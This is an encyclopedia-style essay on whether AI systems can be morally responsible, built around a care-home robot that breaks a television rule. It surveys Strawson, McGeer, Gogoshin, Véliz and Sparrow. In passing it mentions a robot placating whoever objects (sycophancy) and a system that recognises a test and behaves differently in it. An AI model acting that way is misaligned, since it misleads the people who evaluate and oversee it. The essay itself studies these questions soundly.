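# Moral responsibility for machine actions: how AI systems represent norms and respond when people signal a breach

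## What norms, signals of deviation and responsibility are

Moral responsibility for machine actions, a topic in philosophy, computer science and law, concerns who should answer, and to whom, when an AI system does something that the people around it count as wrong. People often hold one another responsible through small exchanges in which one person objects and the other explains, apologises, argues back or does better next time. Philosophers and engineers now ask whether a machine could respond to objections in these ways, and what that would mean for the people who build and run it.

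An invented case illustrates what the exchange requires. A care home has a new assistant robot that can fetch things, answer questions and work the television in the lounge. At eleven in the morning, a resident asks it to put the snooker on, and it changes the channel. Another resident frowns. A passing nurse says, "We don't do that before lunch."

A new human colleague would cope with this easily, but a robot needs three abilities to do so. First, it has to represent the norm, most of which the nurse's sentence leaves out. "That" could mean changing the channel, changing it without asking the room, or showing sport, and "we" could mean the staff or everyone in the building. Second, it has to detect the signal, which is easy with the nurse but hard with the frown, because people also frown when the sun is in their eyes. Third, it has to respond, perhaps by putting the old programme back,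 saying something to both residents, and leaving the television alone tomorrow morning but not tomorrow afternoon. A robot can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may have the house rules in memory but miss the frown, or it may read faces perfectly and apologise, then do the same thing the next day.

### Norms

A norm is a group's standard for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, which its members uphold by how they react to breaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms similarly. Two other accounts are more precise, and each would have a machine look for something different.

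In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Cristina Bicchieri (2014) defines social norms by what people believe about each other. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough of the group conforms. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of the group thinks one ought to conform, and may sanction people who do not. People prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold both beliefs, and their behaviour changes if they lose them. If paying dues is a social norm, for example, the fact that nobody else pays is a fair excuse for not paying. A convention, such as a shared signalling code, needs only the empirical expectation. A moral norm, such as the one against gratuitous harm, binds people whatever others do, so other people's violations do not excuse one's own.

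Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm does. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A norm of cooperation changes the payoffs. Because of sanctions, defecting against a cooperator drops from the best of a player's four outcomes to the third best, and joint cooperation becomes the best. The new game has two equilibria, one where everyone follows the norm and one where nobody does, and which one the players reach depends on their expectations. A norm can therefore persist after people stop supporting it, through what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If every nurse privately finds the television rule pointless but takes the others' compliance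 as approval, the rule stays.

In *What is Law?*, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2012) model how punishment can work without a central enforcer. A seller deals separately with two buyers and can cut corners with either, and only a boycott by both is enough to deter the seller. Each buyer must therefore be willing to punish a wrong done to the other. To do so, the buyers need a reason to take part and a shared way of classing acts as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast prove that a stable order of this kind can exist. On this view, a norm consists of a classification of some conduct as punishable and third parties, people whom the conduct did not harm, who punish it.

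Punishment for breaking a norm can be mild. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, count mockery, criticism and exclusion as punishment, along with physical injury and material loss. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes a range of punishments that starts with mild disapproval. Any such response is a sanction. The essay distinguishes sanctions from retaliation, in which people hit back based only on their own sense of right and wrong.

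That separation helps to interpret the two reactions in the lounge. The frowning resident has lost her programme, so she may be annoyed on her own behalf. The nurse has lost nothing, and by saying "we" she appeals to a classification that others share. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, her remark is much better evidence of a norm than the frown. On Bicchieri's, it is one clue to what staff and residents expect of each other, and the robot could learn more by asking them. The two accounts will usually pick out the same norms, but asking people reveals expectations that nobody has recently needed to enforce, while watching their reactions shows which of the rules they profess they have abandoned.

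Neither account requires a norm to do any good. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule a "silly rule" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers judged many of these practices useless for shooting. Yet when one man made over-long arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the village. A machine that learned arrow-making by keeping only the steps that work would break the rules too. In the paper's simulations, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow held together better after members were wrongly led to doubt how many others still punished breaches, because each encounter involving a silly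 rule gave them new evidence of how many did. The television rule may well be silly in this sense, and a robot that ignored it for that reason would misunderstand the norms of the lounge.

Bicchieri describes a legal norm as an explicit rule that the state formally establishes, and that specifies whom it binds, under what conditions, and what follows from a breach. A social norm is often unspoken, nobody can date its beginning, and its sanctions are informal, such as gossip, ridicule or a bad reputation. In the care home, a statute on who may hand out prescription medicines would be a legal norm, while the television rule is a social one. The distinction is less clear in practice. Even a numerical speed limit takes judgement, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, for example about whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. Enforcement is also costly and error-prone, which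 lets the rule applied in practice drift away from the announced one. A robot that had memorised all the statutes would still have to learn how people apply them.

An instruction tells the machine what to do and comes from a person with authority over it, whereas a norm sets "situation-transcendent standards of correctness", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and does not merely record somebody's preference of the moment. The request for the snooker was an instruction, and the robot breached a norm by obeying it. The nurse's remark can also be taken as an instruction, in which case the robot just switches the channel back. If the robot takes the remark as evidence of a norm, it learns something about how to act tomorrow and with the other residents, and about what to say when somebody next asks for the snooker at eleven. Researchers who want to know whether a machine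 can learn norms therefore leave the norm unstated. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) observes that stating it would reduce the task to following instructions.

### Signals of deviation

A signal of deviation is anything a person says or does that indicates the machine may have broken a norm. Signals range from explicit to faint, and a signal can be explicit about one thing but not another. An order to stop makes clear what to do now, but often not why. A correction like the nurse's identifies the conduct and part of the rule. A complaint usually describes a grievance, but it may arrive days later, and it may go to the manager and never reach the robot. A refusal to cooperate gives less information. A resident who no longer lets the robot bring her tea is objecting to something it did, but her refusal doesn't show what or when. Silence is the faintest signal, because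 if people stop talking when the robot rolls in, they may be objecting to it or may simply have finished their conversation.

Human groups rely heavily on faint signals. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance, displays of disapproval, withdrawal and exclusion as ordinary ways of enforcing norms, none of which has to reveal the rule involved. They also note that online communities often remove or ignore an offending post without explaining why. The Knight essay uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to detect sanctions, connect them to the conduct that caused them, and adjust later conduct.

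Signals and sanctions overlap, but either can occur without the other. A friendly word in private can signal a breach without penalizing whoever committed it. Residents who agree among themselves to stop using a robot are sanctioning it, but the sanction provides no usable signal if nobody tells the robot or its operator. It is also somewhat unclear how a frown penalizes a robot. People mind disapproval, but it affects a robot only to the extent that its makers have designed it to change its behavior in response.

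The person who objects may be wrong. The nurse may have come back from long leave, unaware that the home dropped the rule in the spring. The frowning resident may announce a ban on sport that she has just invented. Day staff and night staff may disagree in good faith, and then there may be no settled norm. An objection is warranted when the alleged breach really occurred, even if the norm itself is vile. Honour killing, one of Bicchieri's main examples, fully meets her definition of a social norm in some communities, and neighbours there who shun a man for sparing his sister are correct that he has broken it. A machine that treated every warranted objection as sufficient reason to conform would have no grounds for rejecting such a norm.

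### Moral responsibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging people morally responsible means crediting them with certain powers and capacities and seeing their behaviour as arising from these in the right way. *Holding others responsible* builds on the philosopher Gary Watson's remark that one is responsible *to* others *for* something, so a theory of responsibility should cover the people who object as well as the person who acted.

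The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) names three conditions that accounts of moral responsibility tend to share: the person had some control over the outcome, knew or could have known what might follow, and chose freely. Philosophers disagree most about freedom, but machines most visibly complicate the other two. The entry illustrates this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability all played a part. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to safety, that she ignored them and failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Her conduct was among the causes, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she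 could have known and done. The same is true of the designers, testers and managers, which is why investigators found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

Causing harm is not enough for moral responsibility. A roof tile that falls on a visitor causes an injury but is not morally responsible for it. Legal liability also differs from moral responsibility. A court may order a manufacturer to pay for a defect without finding anyone at fault, and someone who behaved disgracefully may have broken no law.

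Moral responsibility may come in several kinds. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three. Suppose a nurse, rather than the robot, had switched the channel. If her colleagues call the act high-handed and typical of her, they treat it as an expression of her character, which is attributability. If they ask her why she did it, they treat her as answerable and assess her judgement. If the residents resent her for ignoring them and expect an apology, they hold her accountable and assess her regard for them. On Shoemaker's theory, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins* explains, an agent can be open to some of these responses and not to others. Resentment is one of the reactive attitudes, P. F. Strawson's 1962 term for our responses to how people treat one another, which also include indignation, gratitude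 and guilt.

Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a single, unified account against him. If the kinds of responsibility are distinct, a robot that can give its real reasons might be answerable even though resenting it would be out of place. That position is much harder to hold if responsibility is one thing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts Smith's definition of answerability and applies it to the people who direct AI agents. They are first asked for their reasons, and the presumptive route to blame stays open only if they lack a good justification or excuse. In the care home, "a resident asked for it" might well be a good enough excuse the first time, but it would be a poor one the next morning.

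### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias sets out a working rule for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what happens while the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. Responsibility depends on control, which the operator gains from a manual that describes what the machine will do. For example, a person who uses a candle properly is responsible if it burns down their house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

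Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, at great expense. He also imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The makers could not have predicted either event, because the machines learned the behaviour after delivery, and the owners only switched them on. Better engineering cannot remove such mistakes altogether, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but he considers that unrealistic.

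Matthias's argument is stronger on blame for a particular event than on responsibility in general. He concedes in a note that the lift's maker might still be at fault for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, although the law can hold someone liable for something they didn't control. Losses with no culprit are not new. When a remotely steered Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, he says, no one is responsible and society bears the cost. His new claim is that such cases will become more common. But his examples all end at the accident and don't cover what changes once someone reports a problem. If the nurse's remark reaches someone who can act on it, the care home has had notice, and it is no longer true that nobody could have known. More than twenty years later, *A Pragmatic View of AI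 Personhood* (2025) treats the responsibility gap as open and urges people to fix it.

Matthias was writing about the human side of the responsibility gap. There are three views on whether the machine could fill any of it. The first is that a machine can be responsible if it responds to criticism in the right way. The second is that responsibility requires understanding, feeling or a will of one's own, and that good responses do not supply these. The third is that people and organisations must answer for machines, however well the machines respond. The views differ on five questions: whether a machine can represent the norms that govern its actions, whether it can learn an unstated norm from other people's reactions, whether it notices an objection and stops, whether it responds to the reason behind the objection, and whether its response changes whom people blame.

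## The view that a machine which answers to criticism can be responsible

Philosophers who think that a machine could be responsible usually begin with how people treat one another after something has gone wrong, and consider what the machine is made of later. Strawson (1962) set out this approach in *Freedom and Resentment*, in response to a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything people do. Optimists held that blame and punishment make sense even if determinism is true, because they steer behaviour usefully. Pessimists replied that a wrongdoer has to deserve blame, and that nobody can deserve it without a kind of freedom that determinism rules out.

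Strawson thought both sides had overlooked the familiar fact that people care a great deal about what others feel towards them. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will feel much resentment only in the second case. Resentment expresses a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill, and anyone who makes that demand is prone to such attitudes when others disregard it. Bystanders can feel indignation on a victim's behalf, as the nurse might for the resident who lost her programme. Wrongdoers can feel guilt, which belongs to the same family of attitudes.

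People drop their resentment for two different kinds of reason. Suppose a new carer, rather than the robot, had changed the channel in the lounge. If a colleague explained that she didn't know the rule, the residents might forgive her but would still expect things of her. If a visitor's four-year-old had changed it, they would drop those expectations, at least in their ordinary form. Strawson calls the alternative to such expectations the objective attitude, which means seeing someone as a person to manage, treat, train or avoid. Someone who takes this attitude can talk and even negotiate with the person, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

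Whether a machine can be responsible then depends on whether the objective attitude is the only appropriate one to take toward it. Strawson does not discuss machines, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the question on his approach. In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) contrasts two readings of that approach. On one, being responsible is like being fashionable, in that who counts as responsible depends only on the accepted norms of blame, and there is no further fact to get right. On the other, it is like being red. People identify red things by how they look to human eyes, but a surface is red whether or not anyone is looking, and everyone could be wrong about a particular case.

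On the first reading, a community could make machines responsible just by getting into the habit of blaming them. McGeer finds that hard to accept. In the sixteenth century a French court tried the rats of Autun for stealing grain, and although their advocate won, he never argued that rats were unfit to stand trial. Anyone who thinks the trial was a mistake believes that fitness for blame depends on something in the agent. A conventionalist can reply that this belief only shows how deeply people absorb their own customs. But a defence of machine responsibility based on custom would be worth little, because the next change of custom could undo it.

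### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The usual candidate is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what it would have led to if the reasons had been different. They require regular receptivity, their term for recognising reasons, which means that across a range of possible situations the process would recognise sufficient reasons to act otherwise, some of them moral, in a pattern an outsider could understand. Reactivity, or acting on reasons, can be weak. It is enough that in one possible situation the same process would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and the person would act on it.

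Fischer and Ravizza deliberately set a much higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. People often see that they should stop but carry on anyway, and a theory that required them to act on most of the reasons they recognise would excuse everyone with a weak will. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process that produces the action be the person's own, which it becomes partly through the person's coming to see himself as a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes.

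Receptivity would be the hard part for the care-home robot. It would have to recognise that a house rule, a sleeping resident and the wishes of everyone else in the lounge all count against changing the channel, and that the colour of the remote control does not. Reactivity would be easy by comparison, since it requires only one possible case in which the robot recognises such a reason and leaves the channel alone.

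McGeer agrees that responsible agency depends on responding to moral reasons, but she thinks the usual understanding of this capacity makes blame unfair. Philosophers tend to treat it as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass normally shatters when it falls, and if it doesn't, some chance factor explains why. If chance also explains why someone who can respond to reasons fails to do so on one occasion, that person seems to deserve sympathy more than blame. If laziness explains the failure, the same problem arises with the person's capacity to overcome laziness.

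She avoids this problem by treating responsiveness to reasons as a skill, an idea she takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He observed that each performance of a habit copies the one before, whereas each performance of a skill builds on earlier ones because the agent is still learning. Skills come in degrees, take practice to acquire, and weaken without it. A marksman can practise alone with a target, but a speaker of a language can't practise alone, because speaking well means keeping to standards that other speakers share and keep revising.

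### Why criticism belongs to responsibility itself

McGeer thinks moral reasons are like language in this respect. They largely concern how people should treat one another, and people work that out together by arguing over what a norm requires, extending it to cases nobody foresaw, and sometimes abandoning it. Someone who learned every norm of a community at twenty and then stopped listening would gradually lose touch with them. Keeping up the skill therefore requires continuing feedback from other people. They give much of it by expressing resentment and indignation, which show the wrongdoer that others consider the act a breach and expect an answer. An agent that such feedback could not affect could neither acquire the skill nor keep it.

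So McGeer makes openness to this feedback the one thing an agent must have to be responsible. She adds that the feedback must be "experienced as a form of moral address", so that the agent takes it as a demand that calls for a reply. On her account, signals of deviation help to produce and maintain responsible agents, whereas many other accounts treat blame as a response to someone who is already responsible. If the robot could take the nurse's remark in the lounge as a demand and learn from it, the remark would help to make the robot something one can hold responsible, as well as testing whether it is.

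When such an exchange goes well, McGeer writes, one person blames another, who recognises the blunder, regrets it and undertakes to do better. The first then forgives, which gives the second more confidence for next time. But answering criticism need not mean giving in. The person blamed may become indignant and insist that the critic has misjudged the case, and then the two must work out which of them has missed a reason. This matters for machines because some objections are wrong. Suppose a nurse returns from long leave and objects that a robot has broken the home's television rule, which was dropped in the spring. A robot that told her about the change would be answering her just as fully as one that apologised.

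McGeer doesn't require every exchange to succeed, either. A man who shrugs off all criticism is still a fair target for it if he has the psychological capacity to respond, and she would exempt him only on good evidence of a disorder. She thinks people who tell him "you could have done otherwise" are urging him to do better more than they are stating a fact about the past. On her view, wrongdoers deserve the feedback they need to improve. This is a much milder notion of desert than the pessimists had in mind, and it doesn't include deserved suffering.

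McGeer writes only about people, and she suspects that much of their sensitivity to blame comes from human emotions. Defenders of machine responsibility have to show that something else could make a machine sensitive to blame.

### From people to machines

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that people can hold some machines responsible in some ways without pretending that they resemble human adults. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, says that Tigard builds on Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. A machine with no regard for anyone could not be accountable in Shoemaker's sense, but it might still have a character or exercise judgement, and be responsible in that respect.

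If the care-home robot always sides with whoever spoke to it last, residents could fairly call it a pushover, and that would describe the robot, not its maker. If it can report its actual reasons for acting, they could ask it why it changed the channel. Neither response requires them to resent it. Tigard concedes in his notes that these mechanisms fall short of the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions would be less likely to work on a system that had surpassed humans in general intelligence. He also notes that people fine companies, although a company can hardly respond with the right feelings. His proposal depends on Shoemaker's view, which Smith rejects, that something can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others.

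Gogoshin goes further and argues that a robot which reliably keeps to the moral norms of its surroundings is a morally responsible agent, because people require no more than this of one another when they assign blame. People cannot see one another's motives, rarely ask about them when somebody behaves well, and often hear rationalisations when they ask after bad behaviour. Someone who helps a stranger only to impress onlookers usually receives the same praise as someone who helps out of concern. By accepting such conduct, people reinforce behaviour that fits the norm, whatever the motive.

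In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. The friend finds out and resents him. The act was wrong because it broke a promise, and it would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. The resentment therefore gives the man a second, different reason to keep his word next time: to avoid the discomfort of being resented. Blame works much like conditioning, by pairing that discomfort with the act, and it may even draw his attention away from the promise and towards his own embarrassment. On this analysis, people already program one another. A machine would not need to feel the discomfort, since its designers could program compliance directly.

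Gogoshin and McGeer agree that blame shapes agents but disagree about what it develops. McGeer thinks it develops sensitivity to moral reasons. Gogoshin thinks it directly develops only behaviour, and that moral autonomy, or acting for the moral reason itself, takes other things such as a good upbringing. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (Gogoshin, 2023) argues against McGeer that there is a gap between the practices of blame and genuine sensitivity to moral reasons. A robot that kept to every norm because its makers had programmed it well, but was unaffected by criticism, would be responsible by Gogoshin's 2021 standard but not by McGeer's.

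Gogoshin is right that people cannot see motives, but concludes too much from this. The excuses Strawson describes all concern what was going on in the agent's mind. People usually stop resenting a blow when they learn it was an accident, although the behaviour was the same, so their practices do respond to motives, if fallibly. Gogoshin replies that inquiries into motive affect how people decide on punishment, not their first reaction. But later reactions are part of the practice too, and they would make up much of the interaction between the nurse and a new colleague.

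The standard of reliable behaviour also has the odd result that a robot would be responsible while it behaved well but not once it misbehaved regularly, which is when the people it harmed would most want somebody to answer. Gogoshin accepts that adults who persistently break moral norms, even when others treat them as responsible, lack the capacity for responsibility, and the same reasoning would apply to robots. For such cases Gogoshin proposes social institutions that would step in for wrongdoers, whether robots or people, who cannot make amends and for victims who cannot get them.

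Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, require more than outward compliance. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of the person, on which someone counts as a full member of society by having two "moral powers". The first is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what would make one's own life go well. The second, which is more relevant to responsibility, is the capacity to understand fair principles of cooperation, apply them to cases, and act from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without feelings could in principle have both.

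Understanding and applying principles are intellectual abilities that researchers can test. Acting *from* a principle looks harder to test for, since a machine might merely act in line with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls drew this distinction to exclude citizens who cooperate only while it benefits them, and that such people are disqualified because they will defect when circumstances change. On that reading, a machine acts from a principle if it would stick to it across a wide range of circumstances, including those where breaking it would serve its interests. Researchers could put a system through simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether its conduct depended on which side it was on. They could also look inside the system for the representations that drive its choices. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system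 may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

The argument applies to the ability to grasp, apply and act from a wide range of moral norms, not only Rawls's principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current AI agents have the two powers, or that later ones will acquire them by accident. Designers would have to build them in, along with memory and stable commitments. It is also doubtful whether something that runs for only a few minutes could be a person.

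Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's conclusion is about personhood, not responsibility, but both involve justification. An agent with a sense of justice can offer others reasons they could accept, and that is much of what it means to be answerable. Their view fits less well with McGeer's. They see it as an advantage that designers could make a machine's commitments more durable than a human's. Durable commitments would protect the machine from temptation. But if no objection could change them, the machine would go on enforcing the television rule long after the home had dropped it, and on McGeer's account it would have lost the skill.

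### The argument step by step

The case for machine responsibility can take the following form, which draws mostly on Strawson and McGeer.

1. To be responsible is to be a fitting target of the attitudes and practices by which people hold one another responsible.
2. An agent is a fitting target if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them.
3. This ability is a skill, and an agent has it if other people's criticism can develop and sustain its grasp of moral reasons.
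4. A machine has this skill if it can represent the norms that bear on its actions, notice when people signal a breach, and respond to the reason behind the objection in a way that carries over to its later conduct. It does not need feelings.
5. Some machines can do these things.
6. Some machines can therefore be responsible, to the degree that they have the skill.

The fifth premise is wholly empirical, because only tests can show whether any machine has all the abilities it combines. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still hold that no existing machine is responsible. The third premise is partly empirical, because McGeer and Gogoshin disagree about what blame does to people, and studies of moral development could in principle support one of them. The other premises are philosophical. Critics mostly attack the fourth, arguing that an agent must be conscious or vulnerable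 for blame to reach it, and they can cite McGeer's own phrase "experienced as a form of moral address" in support.

The relevance of evidence about whom people actually blame is less obvious. If people's reactions make someone responsible, as they make clothes fashionable, this evidence comes close to settling whether a machine is responsible. If responsibility is instead something people detect, as they detect redness, their reactions to machines are only a clue, and a machine that imitated remorse well could fool everyone.

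### The thermostat

A critic may say that responding to correction cannot be what makes an agent responsible, because a thermostat also responds to correction. If somebody in a cold room turns up the dial, the heating comes on, yet nobody thinks the thermostat is responsible for the cold.

McGeer's distinction between skills and dispositions excludes a simple thermostat, which responds to the hundredth turn of its dial just as it did to the first and gets no better at heating the room. But a thermostat could record when people turn it up, infer a schedule and adjust the heat in advance, as Matthias's imagined lift adapts to the traffic in its tower. Such a device does develop through human feedback, yet blaming it still seems absurd, so learning from correction is not enough to make a machine responsible.

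The learning thermostat does not grasp why people correct it. It does not meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of regular receptivity, because it registers only temperatures and times, and no other reasons for or against heating a room. It would treat a shivering patient and a child playing with the dial alike. McGeer also requires the agent to take the correction as a demand that it could meet or dispute. In the lounge, a robot with that ability would respond differently to the nurse's remark, to a resident who had just made up a ban on sport, and to someone squinting at the sun. A robot that gave way to all three would be more like the thermostat than its politeness and quick adjustment suggested. Sycophancy, the tendency to placate people whether or not they are right, therefore counts against responsibility on this view.

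Gogoshin has more trouble with the thermostat, because thermostats are very reliable and reliable behaviour is supposed to be enough for moral agency. The natural answer is that a moral agent must meet the many expectations attached to a social role, whereas a thermostat meets only one, but Gogoshin does not say how many are enough. McGeer's account has no sharp threshold either, but she can readily accept this because people also acquire the skill gradually.

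### Maintenance

A second objection grants that the machine may be far more sophisticated than a thermostat. The critic says that the nurse who corrects the robot, like a technician recalibrating a scanner, wants it to work properly. On this view, she is taking the objective attitude toward the robot, which is never enough to hold anyone responsible.

Strawson's remarks on children supply part of a reply. Parents train and manage small children, but also scold and praise them as if they already understood. They can't purely manage a child or purely hold it responsible, because the child is still becoming able to take part in moral relationships. The scolding and praise begin as a rehearsal and gradually become the real thing. So a correction that trains somebody may also be a way of holding them responsible. But parents have good grounds for treating a child's half-formed responses as a beginning,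 since nearly all children grow into adults who can respond fully. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for a robot, which might never develop that ability.

Gogoshin would reply that if shaping behaviour through approval and disapproval is maintenance, then people constantly maintain one another, and the critic has to explain why the practice counts as responsibility only among people. This is effective against anyone who claims that human blame always appeals to reasons. It does little to show that a machine can be responsible, because the critic can agree that some human blame is mere conditioning and say that responsibility doesn't depend on that kind of blame.

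A better reply depends on how the correction produces its effect. A technician can adjust a scanner without the scanner representing the reason for the adjustment. But when the nurse says, "We don't do that before lunch," her sentence can improve the robot's conduct only if the robot works out which act she meant, which rule lies behind her objection, and where else that rule applies. If it does, her words change the robot through their meaning, as they would change a colleague. If her complaint instead goes to an engineer who alters the robot overnight, the robot may behave just as well the next morning, but the engineer, not the robot, understood her criticism. The objection holds in this second case but, if McGeer is right, not in the first.

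Someone watching in the lounge can't always tell which case a given machine falls under. A robot might apologise to the nurse at eleven, retain nothing of the conversation by noon, and improve only when its makers next retrain it. One useful check is to give the machine a mistaken correction. A scanner will accept a bad setting from a technician, but a robot that had followed the nurse's reasons could sometimes tell her that she was mistaken and explain why.

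## The view that responsibility needs understanding, feeling or a will of one's own

Even if the care-home robot passes that check and learns from the sound corrections, many philosophers would deny that it is responsible for anything it does in the lounge. They disagree about what it lacks, and a reader can accept one of their arguments and reject the rest.

### Feeling

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that matches a person molecule for molecule and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines such a being giving to charity, insulting people and apologising to them, all without feeling anything. She argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are not moral agents either, because they also have no experiences.

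Véliz argues that an agent is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons, which requires valuing something. Only a sentient being, one that can at least feel pleasure and pain, can value anything, so a being without sentience is not morally responsible. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain. She thinks a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, with no idea what aching arms are like and no desire to relieve them. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

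Véliz does not require people to have felt the particular pain they respond to, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also thinks that sentience is not enough for full moral agency. Psychopaths feel pain, and some are highly intelligent, but they show no real guilt or remorse, and she agrees with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents. She accepts that her view therefore excludes some humans from full moral agency.

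Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the most thorough reply. Semler divides moral agency into four abilities (acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding them) and argues that none requires consciousness. Pain is the hardest case. People have a first-person concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, and a third-person concept, which they use when somebody else is hurt. A being with only the third-person concept could still know how pain changes what people do, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations, since people can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though nobody can imagine what that suffering is like.

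But everyone who thinks about octopuses has felt some pain, and Véliz claims only that some experience of it is necessary. Semler concedes this, and also that no known being understands morality without consciousness. Semler still argues that someone who has never been a refugee can grasp why a refugee's situation matters morally. If their own unrelated sorrows make this possible, Semler says, Véliz has to explain how, and why detailed knowledge of the refugee's life would not do instead.

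The challenge is a good one about *knowing* what is wrong, but it is weaker about caring. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without feeling. Semler answers that an agent without consciousness could still desire that others be well off, because on a widely held view a desire is whatever state combines with beliefs to produce action. Véliz would presumably call that state another number on the list. They disagree about what a desire is, and examples of helpful robots will not change either one's mind.

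Semler also concedes that the reply does not answer theories that put emotions at the centre of responsibility, including Strawson's. Anyone who bases a case for machine responsibility on Strawson's theory, as McGeer's account suggests doing, therefore cannot simply reuse Semler's defence.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Gudmunsen restricts this argument to non-humans, since people do know that other people are conscious. Companies are the natural example. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, observes that customers blame and boycott a company that pollutes a river, although they know that the company itself feels nothing. Véliz's premises seem to exclude companies from moral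 agency too, unless the feelings of the people inside them count. If those feelings do count, the example of companies doesn't support the case for robots, which have no people inside them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, connects feeling to responsibility through punishment. He imagines an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. He argues that holding it responsible means regarding it as fit to be blamed and therefore punished, so it must at least be conceivable that someone could punish it. Punishment, in his view, must make the offender suffer. An army could dock the machine's wages, restrain it or destroy it, and this might satisfy people's wish for revenge, but it would not be punishment unless the machine suffered.

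Sparrow also sets a high standard for the machine's suffering. If the machine turned out to be innocent, its punishers would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that met this standard would be a full moral person, and losing it in battle would be as grave as losing a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. Until machines meet that standard, he thinks, autonomous weapons will be like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

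Courtenage replies that Sparrow's view of punishment is too narrow, since people punish companies even though companies have no conscious experience. A fine can deter, and a ban can protect the public, whether or not the offender feels it. Only retribution clearly requires suffering. Sparrow could answer that a fine on a company usually hurts somebody, such as a shareholder or a manager. But his argument also depends on treating punishment as the test of all responsibility. The argument is strongest for war crimes, where a grieving relative may want to know whether the killer has suffered enough. The nurse in the lounge wants an explanation and a quiet morning, and on Shoemaker's view a machine could owe her the explanation even if it cannot suffer.

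### Vulnerability

Most writers on the responsibility gap, including Matthias, trace it to a lack of knowledge or control. Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024) calls these conditions a red herring. Evidence from the cognitive sciences shows that people also have trouble knowing what they are doing and controlling it, so if such failings ruled out responsibility, people would not be responsible for much of what they do. Vallor and Vierkant locate the new difficulty in a "vulnerability gap" between people and AI systems. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, a description of a doctoral project they supervise, calls this gap a critical imbalance.

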